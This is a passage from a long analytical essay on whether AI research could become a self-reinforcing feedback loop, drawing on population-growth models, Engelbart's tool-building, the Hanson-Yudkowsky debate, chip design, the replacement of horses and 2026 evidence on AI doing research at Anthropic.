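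There is good evidence of acceleration over the last few centuries, and it is plausible in its own right that more people produce more inventions. But the evidence that one equation held for ten thousand years is poor, so a forecast about AI shouldn't rely on it.

### How the population loop lost a link

World population grew fastest in the 1960s, at about 2 percent a year. On the earlier pattern, it would have doubled from 3.7 billion in 1970 to 7.4 billion by about 1995, but by 1990 it had reached only 5.3 billion, well below that path. Growth slowed because families had fewer children as they became richer, not because of famine or a shortage of land. Demographers call this change the demographic transition.

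Kremer's fuller model shows how the loop could bring this about. The simple version assumes that population catches up with technology at once. But families can have only so many children, so as technology advances faster, population growth lags behind and income per person rises. In a poor society, higher income leads to more births and more surviving children. Past a certain income, the effect reverses, partly because higher wages and better opportunities for women mean that parents give up more income when they spend time raising children. Extra output then raises income per person without increasing the population.

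People still had ideas, and ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer led to a larger population. Losing that link was enough to stop the acceleration, because the number of inventors stopped rising with output. In a version of the model that Kremer takes from the economist Charles Jones, steady technological progress requires a growing population, so losing the link could eventually slow progress as well.

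In Yudkowsky's bond analogy, families started spending some of the interest instead of reinvesting it all. Parents who have two children and pay for both to go to university are still reinvesting, but in skill instead of numbers. A society can also move more of its people into research. Both help keep ideas coming, but the share of people who go to university or work in research can't exceed 100%, whereas population could keep growing until land or food ran out.

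### AI workers in place of children

Some economists expect AI to restore the missing link. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that if AI can do people's work, output can buy labour. A company that wants twice as many workers could buy twice as many computers instead of waiting for a generation to grow up. In standard growth models, doubling the workers and machines doubles output even without new ideas. The additional workers also find new ideas, so output more than doubles, leaving proportionally more to invest in the next round. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) credits the researcher Tom Davidson with a shorter version of this argument, in which ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas.

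If AI can replace labour completely, however, there is no obvious equivalent of the demographic transition. Higher incomes led parents to want fewer children, but the number of AI workers depends on the people who own the computers, and owners generally buy more of an asset that pays well. The loop could still break if chips or electricity ran short, or if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose faster than the cost of AI workers fell. But rising incomes probably wouldn't break it, and the restored loop would multiply AI systems while the number of people stayed roughly the same.

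### Books, methods and unchanged brains

A population can also have more ideas without growing, if it gets better at keeping and testing the ones it has. Writing would have let the Tasmanians recover their bone tools. Printing made copies cheap, so a reader in another country could find an error in a book and publish the correction. Science added ways of deciding what to believe, such as controlled experiments and published methods that others can repeat. A better method of testing improves later findings, including findings about how to test, which makes science one of the closest historical parallels to an AI laboratory that improves its own research process.

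Brains changed little in the meantime. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* says that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and that even much later estimates for the modern brain put its origin at 40,000 years ago. Farming, metalworking, writing and cities all appeared within the last 10,000 years, so most of the speedup in progress came from something other than better brains. This fits the concentration claim well, since records and methods kept improving while brains stayed much the same.

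But the same brain can learn to do new things. Nobody could read before writing was invented, and a reader with a pencil can follow a proof much too long to hold in their head. Average scores on intelligence tests also rose in many countries during the twentieth century, far too quickly for genes to be the cause. Longer schooling is one common explanation, although psychologists disagree about how much of the rise reflects general ability and how much reflects practice with abstract puzzles.

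The same problem comes up when researchers try to define AI that surpasses people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, calls human performance "a moving target" because education and technology keep raising it. The report therefore uses a fixed benchmark of large groups of experts with the technology and culture of 2010.

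The premise that the loop does little to alter human abilities is therefore too strong for these older loops. Culture made people much more capable, although each child had to start from scratch and the gains took generations. Recorded knowledge was useless until somebody had learned it, so a society that wanted more from its libraries had to educate readers. A language model can train on the same library and use what it learns to write code or plan an experiment, even if nobody has read the books in decades. With AI, improving recorded knowledge therefore no longer requires making people more capable.

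### Eighteen times the researchers

Progress still took effort after records and methods improved. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and finds that productivity has been falling sharply across many industries. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. Companies kept the doublings going by adding researchers, and it takes more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s.

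World population has only a little more than doubled since 1970, so most of those additional researchers must have come from a growing share of people and money going into chips. That share can't grow indefinitely, and slower population growth makes it even harder to keep adding researchers. The demographic transition and falling research productivity lead to the same shortage of researchers, which is one reason economists are so interested in the prospect of AI systems that do research.

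Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on an earlier version of the paper objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as the first one, so the next doubling adds over 30 million times as much density as the first did, and it would be strange if that took no more effort. This is a good point about how much researchers achieve, but a feedback loop still dies out if ideas get harder to find faster than each gain helps the search. Chip designers had ever-faster computers throughout, and they still needed 18 times as many people.

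An AI that does research would face the same trend, represented by $\beta$ in the earlier growth model. Unlike the chip industry, it could add researchers as fast as it could add computers. The 18-fold figure doesn't show whether that would be enough to offset the trend, because the figure comes from an industry whose researchers were people.

### Genes, culture and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues sort the ways in which AI could improve itself by comparing them with three ways in which humans became more capable.

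| Mechanism | In human history | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Slow change in the brain, which people could not edit | Changes to code, model designs and chips, which AI can make quickly |
| Culture | Textbooks, tools and other records that save later generations effort | Proofs, software and other output that later models can look up or train on |
| Division of labour | Specialists who free one another's time | Groups of AI agents that specialise and use the savings to grow |

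Genewein and colleagues consider culture and division of labour the main reasons people became more capable in the recent past. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, however many physics books he owned. The AI counterpart of culture can be powerful without any change to a system's design. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better than any human at chess and Go by learning from games it played against itself, while its design stayed fixed. Division of labour is less certain to matter for AI. Genewein and colleagues note that groups of AI agents today often gain from having many copies work in parallel rather than from real specialisation.

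People became vastly more capable without a new kind of brain, which supports the view that other systems can too. If AI progress came mainly from accumulated knowledge and cooperation, people could contribute to it much as they contribute to science now. Even then, a copy of a trained model would already have everything the original learned, an advantage that no school can give people.

The comparison with genes is the loosest of the three, because natural selection was undirected, while engineers change AI designs deliberately. It also points to the largest difference between people and AI, which is that no worker in human history could redesign their own brain. We therefore can't tell from history how quickly a loop would run with workers who could. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that recursive self-improvement has no historical precedent on which to base a forecast.

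### Workers who were also the people served

In Kremer's loop, the food that supported another inventor also supported another human life, so nobody had to decide to share the gains with people. AI workers run on chips and electricity. When a company spends its revenue on more AI workers, it adds to the workforce without feeding anyone, and people gain only if they own the company, use what it makes, or receive some of the money through wages or taxes.

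Individuals gained most after the loop lost the link from higher output to more people. In the simple model, population grows until income is back where it began, so thousands of years of invention produce many more people who are no better off than their ancestors. The average person became much richer only when families stopped having more children as output rose, so being part of the loop does not explain why people did well.

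People might do very well out of an AI loop without doing any of the work, if enough of its output went to them. But they would have less leverage than Kremer's farmers, whose loop could not continue without them. Genewein and colleagues argue that even if people could add nothing to a superintelligence's thinking, people would still be needed to use it for things that people find worthwhile. That gives people a continuing role as customers. AI companies need revenue to buy chips, so for now the loop depends on people who pay for its products. But a customer who stops paying doesn't stop research as long as investors or other companies will cover the cost.

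## Tools that build tools and the people who used them

In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, deliberately tried to start a feedback loop, unlike the unplanned ones that ran through population and printed books. He wanted a small team to build computer tools that made people more capable, and then to use those tools to build better ones. If his plan had worked, people would have been among the parts that improved, whereas under the concentration claim they mostly aren't.

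Chip design is a second precedent, because engineers design each generation of chips on computers that run on the previous one. Working horses are a gloomier comparison. They did a large share of the economy's work for centuries, had no part in improving it, and lost nearly all of it within about fifty years.

### Engelbart's system of person and tools

Most people can't multiply 427 by 784 in their heads but can do it on paper. Nielsen (2015), in notes on Engelbart's work, points out that this is strange, since the only addition is some wood pulp and graphite. Engelbart's answer was that the paper is only one part of a larger system. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) names four things that extend a person's basic abilities. Artifacts are physical objects for handling things or symbols, such as a pencil. Language is the concepts and symbols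 a person thinks with, here including the digits. Methodology is how the person organises the work, in this case long multiplication. Training is the practice that makes the other three usable.

Engelbart treated all of this as one system, a "Human using Language, Artifacts, and Methodology, in which he is Trained", and argued that researchers should redesign it as a whole. He illustrated this with an imaginary writing machine that copied a passage when the writer ran a stylus over it. The machine would save retyping, but it would also let people write down thoughts in any order and sort them out later, or keep files that had previously been too much trouble. Those habits would make other small changes worthwhile, so anyone who measured only typing speed would miss most of the benefit.

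A year earlier, Engelbart (1962) had proposed a way to begin. A group of four to six programmers would develop tools to help them do the kind of programming their research required. Each improvement would therefore help with the next, which Engelbart called the "regenerative" feature of the plan. He expected the gains to be obvious without careful measurement, and suggested a more scientific approach only if nothing had clearly improved after a year or so.

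He chose programmers partly because their work is easy to check. He wrote that few other solutions to complex problems can be tested so easily with the question "Does it actually work?" AI laboratories have made the most progress with code for much the same reason.

The report also contains a fictional visit to a future laboratory, where three people with the new tools are perhaps ten times as effective as three without them. Newcomers there become much more capable after fifteen hours of training from the computer. These numbers were only hopes, but the scenario shows that Engelbart expected people to do the research, use its results and get better at their work in every round.

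In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated its tools, including the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked text. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

### Why the team did not pull ahead

In November 2008, at the start of their debate, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool. It would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the best versions secret, and reveal itself only when it could beat most of the world's industries. Hanson thought Engelbart had come closest to trying this, although Engelbart never planned to take over anything. Why did his team not pull ahead even a little?

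Hanson answered in *Friendly Teams*, on Overcoming Bias, that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ideas, and that these insights usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use such tools. Engelbart had the big ideas decades early. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and watched a demonstration of modern software.

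Yudkowsky's reply, which appears in the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, was that too little of the gain could be reinvested. He uses $k$ for the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If the first improvement has size 1 and each one leads to $k$ times as much again, the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \qquad \text{for } k<1.$$

With $k = 0.1$, the total is about 1.11, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the first improvement. With $k = 0.9$, the total is 10. If $k$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

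Yudkowsky gives two reasons why $k$ was small for Engelbart. One is that computers helped with the visible part of thinking. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the mental work of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter. The actual gain would then be 2 percent. The hard part of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, and this happens in brain processes that a computer mouse can't affect.

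The other reason is that most of the progress the team used came from elsewhere. Engelbart's programmers could improve their editor but not the factory that made their computer. If a group produces 1 percent of the advances it depends on, making the group 50 percent more productive speeds up those advances overall by only half a percent.

These numbers are illustrations, and Yudkowsky admits he was reading heavily between the lines of one paper by Engelbart. Hanson found the low estimates hard to believe. He asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10 percent more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that a large gain in office work wouldn't matter unless it led to tools that produced further gains.

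The two explanations are compatible, since a small group that needs thousands of other people's insights will produce only a small share of the progress it uses. But Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about what would remove this limit. Yudkowsky thought a tool that did the intellectual work itself would remove it, because the tool's makers could then do without the thousands of engineers outside. Hanson saw no reason why a few AI minds should escape a limit that had held back a team of people. If he was right, a laboratory needs a wide community however clever its AI is, and people would have a lasting place in it as builders and users. But very large numbers of AI agents also build and use tools, and they might come to supply the small insights too. They would then provide the wide community Hanson thought necessary, without giving people much to do.

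Engelbart's case can't settle this, because his tools never did the intellectual work and because his money ran out. It does show that tools spread more easily than the training that was supposed to go with them. Hundreds of millions of people use a mouse, and hardly any of them retrained their way of thinking as he had hoped. (Current proposals for people and AI to improve together face the same difficulty.)

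One reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where the debate took place, objected that Engelbart had more or less succeeded. The reader argued that the internet, search engines and fast computers together do what UberTool was meant to do, for everyone at once. The reader cited chip design as evidence, since nobody could arrange two billion transistors on a new chip without using current chips.

### Chips designed on older chips

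Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, and people drew its layout by hand. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. A person placing one transistor every second, day and night, would need about 2,500 years to lay it out, so software had to take over that work.

| Step | Around 1970 | In the mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
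| Deciding what the chip should do, and at what cost | Engineers and managers | Engineers and managers |
| Describing the circuit | Engineers draw it | Engineers write code that describes its behaviour, sometimes with AI |
| Turning the description into logic gates | Engineers | Software |
| Placing and wiring the parts | People with drawing tools | Software, within limits that engineers set |
| Checking the design | Engineers, with some simulation | Software runs the checks and engineers choose most of them |
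| Approving it for manufacture | Engineers and managers | Engineers and managers |

Engineers automated the steps for which they could define precisely what counts as a correct or better result. A layout, for example, is better if the wires are shorter and the signals arrive on time. Engineers still choose what to build and do much of the work of checking whether the design does what they meant. Checking grew as designs grew, and it now often takes more effort than writing the design.

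AI has begun to do some of the work of designing chips. Google has used reinforcement learning to place the large blocks on several generations of its AI chips, although outside researchers dispute how much better this method is than conventional software. Synopsys and Cadence, which make chip-design software, sell AI tools that search for good settings and help engineers write design code. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini language models propose changes to code and automatic tests score them, had removed some unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google chip. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, so an AI had changed the hardware for its successors. The gain was tiny, since ordinary design software would have found the same saving at a later step.

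Computing power fed back into its own improvement in all of this. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described Intel as a self-improving superintelligence made of people and computers. Faster chips let Intel run more detailed simulations, and its software took over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each design. Yet Intel did not pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Naam observed that the growth of large technology companies tends to slow as they get bigger, because other forces counteract the feedback.

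Company growth is an odd measure here. Intel's sales depend on demand for computers, so they could level off while its chips kept improving at the same pace, as chips did for decades. The eighteenfold rise in the number of chip researchers is better evidence that the feedback was too weak to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

Yudkowsky had a similar view of chips. He thought some of the ways computers help to make computers came close to a repeatable cycle, but he doubted that they compounded strongly enough to push $k$ above 1, even for somebody who made their own chips and generated their own electricity. More broadly, he argued that a group's improvements can feed back only through the parts of a process it has "swallowed", meaning brought under its own control. A company that buys its chips can't make them better, however good its software becomes. And when a laboratory finds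 a way to make a chip 50 percent faster, somebody has to build a factory before anyone benefits.

AI companies do more of the work in the loop themselves than Engelbart did. They write their own training code, produce much of their own data and increasingly supply their own research labour, and they can adopt a better training method without building a factory. But even Google, which designs its own chips, relies on other companies to manufacture them. Chip design suggests that the speed of the loop depends heavily on how much of the work is left to outsiders.

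The history of chip design is also fairly encouraging about people's role, up to a point. Software took over most of the individual design decisions, and the industry went on employing more engineers. They moved to the steps that software couldn't do, and that work grew every year because people wanted more and better chips. This can continue only if there are still steps that people do better than software.

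### Horses before and after the tractor

The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how new technology also kept creating work for horses for a time. A horse can pull about 50 times as much on a canal as it can with a cart on a road, so some people expected canals to make most transport horses unnecessary. But cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods, and total demand for horses held steady or grew. After the railways arrived, the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. Passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, though, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

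The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to an essay by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee excerpted by Equitable Growth. By 1960 there were three million horses, though the comparison is a little rough because the earlier figure includes mules. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the fall from the peak at 70 percent by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960.

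Tractors took a long time to replace horses on American farms. A tractor maker's sales booklet from 1915 assured farmers they would always need some horses for light jobs. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 percent had a tractor and no draft animals. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses, but manufacturers kept improving them.

Horses contributed to production but not to improving it. They ploughed the fields that fed the engineers, and no doubt hauled some of the steel for the first tractors, but they had no role in design or testing. They were like the power station that supplies an AI laboratory in this respect. Breeders and harness makers improved what a horse could do, but nobody could redesign a horse as quickly as an engine. When a better source of power arrived, engineers' methods for improving it did not depend on horses.

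Comparative advantage, the principle that everyone has something at which they are relatively less bad, seems to imply that horses should have kept some of their work. In the essay's example, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is a ton carried for a mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse is relatively better at ploughing, where the tractor does 5 times as much rather than 10.

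Suppose a farmer has three acres to plough each day and can hire out any spare capacity for transport. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it has two-fifths of a day left and moves 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has three-fifths of a day left and moves 30, so the horse adds 10 ton-miles a day. If freight pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $1 a day in income. If its food and care cost $1.20 a day, the farmer is better off without it. The farmer can use comparative advantage to decide which job to give the horse, but the horse may still earn less than it costs to keep.

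Hay did get cheaper, halving in price between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the decline of horses but didn't stop it. The essay's author suggests in the comments that other costs, such as shelter and the farmer's time, didn't fall in the same way. A reader adds that towns rebuilt their roads to suit cars, so horses became less useful even though they were as strong as ever. The reader expects something similar for people whose job is mainly to communicate with colleagues, if most of those colleagues become AI systems.

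### Leontief's comparison and the replies

In 1983, the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief wrote that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He concluded that the role of people as the most important factor of production would shrink, as the role of horses in farming had shrunk before tractors eliminated it. The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces the passage.

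Leontief's warning about measurement is less famous and probably more useful. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he asks what happens if we measure the productivity of horses as we usually measure that of workers, by dividing total output by their number. Suppose a farm with ten horses harvests 100 tons of grain, and later, with tractors and two horses, it harvests 120 tons. Output per horse has risen from 10 tons to 60, although the horses are no stronger and the farmer is about to get rid of them. In the same way, a telephone company's calls per operator peak when only one operator is left.

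AI companies use the same kind of ratio when they report how much more code each engineer now produces. A rising ratio might mean that AI has made the engineers more valuable, or that it is doing their work while they are still employed.

Leontief expected unemployment to climb, but it hasn't so far. *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2016) recounts that the US unemployment rate was above 10 percent when he published an essay on the subject in 1982, but 5.5 percent or lower in several later periods. Technology did harm particular groups of workers and contributed to unequal wages. The lack of mass unemployment is evidence about the machines of those decades, though. In 1900, someone could have pointed to an even longer record of failed predictions about horses.

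Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *The race between machines and humans*, offer a reason why people might fare differently from horses. Machines take over old tasks, but the economy also creates new, more complex ones, at which people have an advantage that horses did not. This fits chip engineers well. It is only partly right about horses, because the railways did give them new work, though it was no more complex than the old. Horses were replaced when a machine could do both the old jobs and the new ones. By this argument, people are safe as long as they can learn new tasks before AI does.

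The author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketches a small model of this race in the comments. Output comes partly from people with equipment and partly from machines that need no people:

$$Y = A_h L^{\alpha}K_h^{1-\alpha} + A_r K_r.$$

$L$ is the number of workers, $K_h$ the equipment they use, and $K_r$ the equipment that runs by itself. $A_h$ and $A_r$ measure how good each technology is. Owners move equipment to wherever it earns more, until the last piece earns the same in both places. In that case the wage $w$ is proportional to $A_h(A_h/A_r)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, and its growth rate is

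$$g_w = \frac{g_h - (1-\alpha)\,g_r}{\alpha},$$

where $g_h$ and $g_r$ are the growth rates of $A_h$ and $A_r$.

With the usual value of two-thirds for $\alpha$, wages hold steady if the technology that helps people improves a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If the replacing technology improves by 10 percent a year and the helping technology by 2 percent, wages fall by about 2 percent a year, which would halve them in roughly 35 years. If the helping technology improves by 4 percent instead, wages rise by 1 percent a year. Wages fall because owners move equipment from workers to machines that use it better, not because people get worse at their jobs. In an AI laboratory the scarce equipment is computing power, and a researcher may find it hard to justify an experiment if an AI could make better use of the same chips. The model assumes that the output of workers and the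 output of machines simply add up, so it doesn't apply to work that needs a person at some step.

Other replies to Leontief don't depend on the value of human labour. Leontief gave one himself in his 1979 article, writing that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and support the incomes of people who worked less. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own capital, so they can live on the profits of machines even if nobody will pay for their work. They acknowledge that capital ownership is very unequal and has become more so.

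People also decide, as customers, what is worth making. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that buyers often want to deal with another human being. Similarly, racing and pony rides still require an actual horse. Another reader of the horse essay jokes that, from a horse's point of view, the Amish are an "aligned superintelligence". The Amish still farm with horses because of how they have chosen to live. Unlike the horses, people have a say in such choices, at least for now.

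Votes, property and spending could protect people's incomes, and votes could also give people authority over AI development, but none of these makes anyone's work useful to the next AI system. Customers may insist on a human nurse, but few will care whether a person or an AI wrote the code that trained the model they use. A law could require a human reviewer, but voters would have to want one enough to accept slower or more expensive AI.

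### Whether self-improvement marks a break

Vinding thinks the idea of machines taking over their own improvement exaggerates what is new. The latest tools have always helped to build the next ones, and computers have long done calculations in that process that no person could do. The system that improves itself has always been the entire economy, which includes people, tools, companies and trade. An AI that could program better than any person would remove one bottleneck. Vinding argues that even with a million times as many programmers, a shortage of chips or energy would soon limit progress, and relieving that shortage would require the rest of the economy.

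This is a good objection to the idea that one program could outpace the rest of the world in a week. Its strength depends on how far software can improve before the shortage slows it, which Vinding doesn't establish. It is also less reassuring for people than it may seem, because horses were part of the economy in 1900 and the economy kept improving without them.

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, defended the older argument. They wrote that it was meant to answer people who thought AI could never far exceed human ability, and that recursive self-improvement was one clear way it could. Modern AI has shown that there may be other ways, since engineers might stumble on a system with dangerous abilities before it does much to improve itself. One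 commenter found this history too tidy because the institute had originally set out to build a self-improving AI.

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that improving AI is one of many things people do, so AI should become good at it at about the same time as it becomes good at other things. AI would take over parts of the work while people still added value in the rest, and progress would speed up over years. He didn't regard $k = 1$ as a critical threshold either. He expected gains to produce further gains well before anything dramatic happened, as long as the process was slow at first. Soares answered that his own view didn't rest on self-improvement. He expected a sudden jump because something had let humans do science when chimpanzees couldn't, and AI might cross a similar threshold. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had probably conflated this kind of threshold with the one for self-improvement.

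By 2022 the two sides disagreed less about whether AI would improve AI than about whether anyone would see it coming. Christiano made a prediction that could help decide this. He expected that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, and his best guess was about a trillion. A steady rise in both would support his view, while a doubling of research speed when AI still earned little elsewhere would be evidence for a break that begins inside the laboratories.

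Vinding expects chips and energy to limit progress. One could test this at a laboratory whose computing power stays fixed for several years while AI does more and more of its research. If the laboratory finds better methods at an increasing rate, chips and energy are not the limit, but if progress flattens until new hardware arrives, they are. To separate Hanson's view from Yudkowsky's, one could watch a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers. Yudkowsky would expect its lead to grow with each generation once AI does most of the intellectual work, whereas Hanson would expect competitors to keep up through shared ideas, suppliers and tools.

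Either outcome could leave people with useful work or with none. A gradual change replaced the horse as thoroughly as a sudden one would have. Better evidence of whether people will still have useful work would be how long they keep a new task before AI takes it over, and whether that time is getting shorter. Output per researcher won't help, for the reason Leontief gave. A laboratory could learn more by running some projects with half the usual human time and the same AI and computing power, and seeing how much worse the results were.

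## Which steps of AI research people still do

In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and can often run a well-defined experiment better than a skilled person. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to believe. People and AI increasingly share the choice of what to try next. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, and other companies may divide the work differently.

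### Writing code

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code itself, so engineers no longer have to paste in its suggestions. Anthropic thinks the 80 percent figure is too low because its records miss some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include code that ordinary programs generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

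The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this ratio almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, tried to work out how much more research gets done as a result. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models he used imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about lines is a strong one, because an AI may use more of them for the same job or write code that nobody would have missed. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic gives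 it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't save four years of anyone's time.

Staff surveys don't settle how much AI contributes to research. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered this very unlikely. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report,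 for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also noted that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

There is better evidence that the code works. Anthropic uses another Claude model to judge how often Claude Code clearly succeeds at a task without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, for which the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, the success rate rose from 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

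Code also has to be clear enough for others to build on. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude was worse than people at writing such code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026, though not all staff agreed. One employee had written no code for about five months. Engineers still direct the work and review the code, and their reviews have become a bottleneck.

### Running experiments

Anthropic gives every new model the same small research task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

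Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to people, since it doesn't show what a good engineer could achieve in a month. But in less than a year, Claude went from slightly below the human mark to thirteen times it, on the same code and with the same checks.

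Models have also become much better at repeating other people's experiments. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the code and data behind them. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored close to the maximum.

METR measures progress across a wider range of mostly software tasks with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people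 METR tested. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so a laboratory can't use its results without checking them. A program can do this when the answer is checkable, but otherwise a person may need hours to tell a good result from a bad one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that three of its measures of AI ability had begun to rise faster, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these subjects are easy to check automatically, and companies have deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, although it had too little older data to be confident. Research includes problems like those in WeirdML, so progress on familiar coding tasks may exaggerate how quickly AI is improving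 at research as a whole.

### Choosing the next experiment

The speed test defines success in advance, and Claude only has to find a way to achieve it. In April 2026 Anthropic published a more open-ended project, in which a group of Claude agents worked on a problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

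Anthropic scored the work by how much of a gap it closed. The bottom of the gap is how well the weak supervisor does on its own. The top is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the strong model learns from the weak one instead, the share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{\text{its score} - \text{bottom}}{\text{top} - \text{bottom}}.$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60 questions right out of 100 and the strong model gets 80 after training on correct answers. A supervision method that brings the strong model to 70 has recovered half of the gap.

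Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97 percent. In this example, the humans would get about 65 answers right and the agents about 79. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or less than $25 an hour. Two people working ordinary weeks would have put in about 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as long. When each attempt gets a score, that many extra attempts would help even a researcher with mediocre ideas.

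Anthropic's researchers chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents scored 97 percent on small models, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and the score did not predict this. The project shows that agents can choose a long series of experiments well enough to raise a score, which is impressive, but it is much weaker evidence that they can find methods a laboratory would want to use.

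Anthropic also compared models with researchers at choosing the next step. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour, all from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers were working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

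This test favored the models because Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researchers went wrong. Anthropic therefore repeated it on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

Which of them would choose better over a whole project depends on how often the researcher goes astray. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of all decisions are like the 129 detours and the rest are like the 127 strong moves. Taking 20 percent as Mythos Preview's score on the strong moves, it would make the better choice in a fraction

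$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

of decisions. This is more than half only if $q$ is above 0.68. If researchers go astray a third of the time, the model wins about 35 percent of the comparisons, and a laboratory that let it make every decision would usually get worse ones.

The calculation is crude because it counts all wins equally, however much each was worth. A single detour can waste a week, so a model that prevented a few of them could be useful even if it lost most comparisons. A researcher can also ask for the model's suggestion and then decide whether to follow it, though this is difficult because people on a detour usually don't know it.

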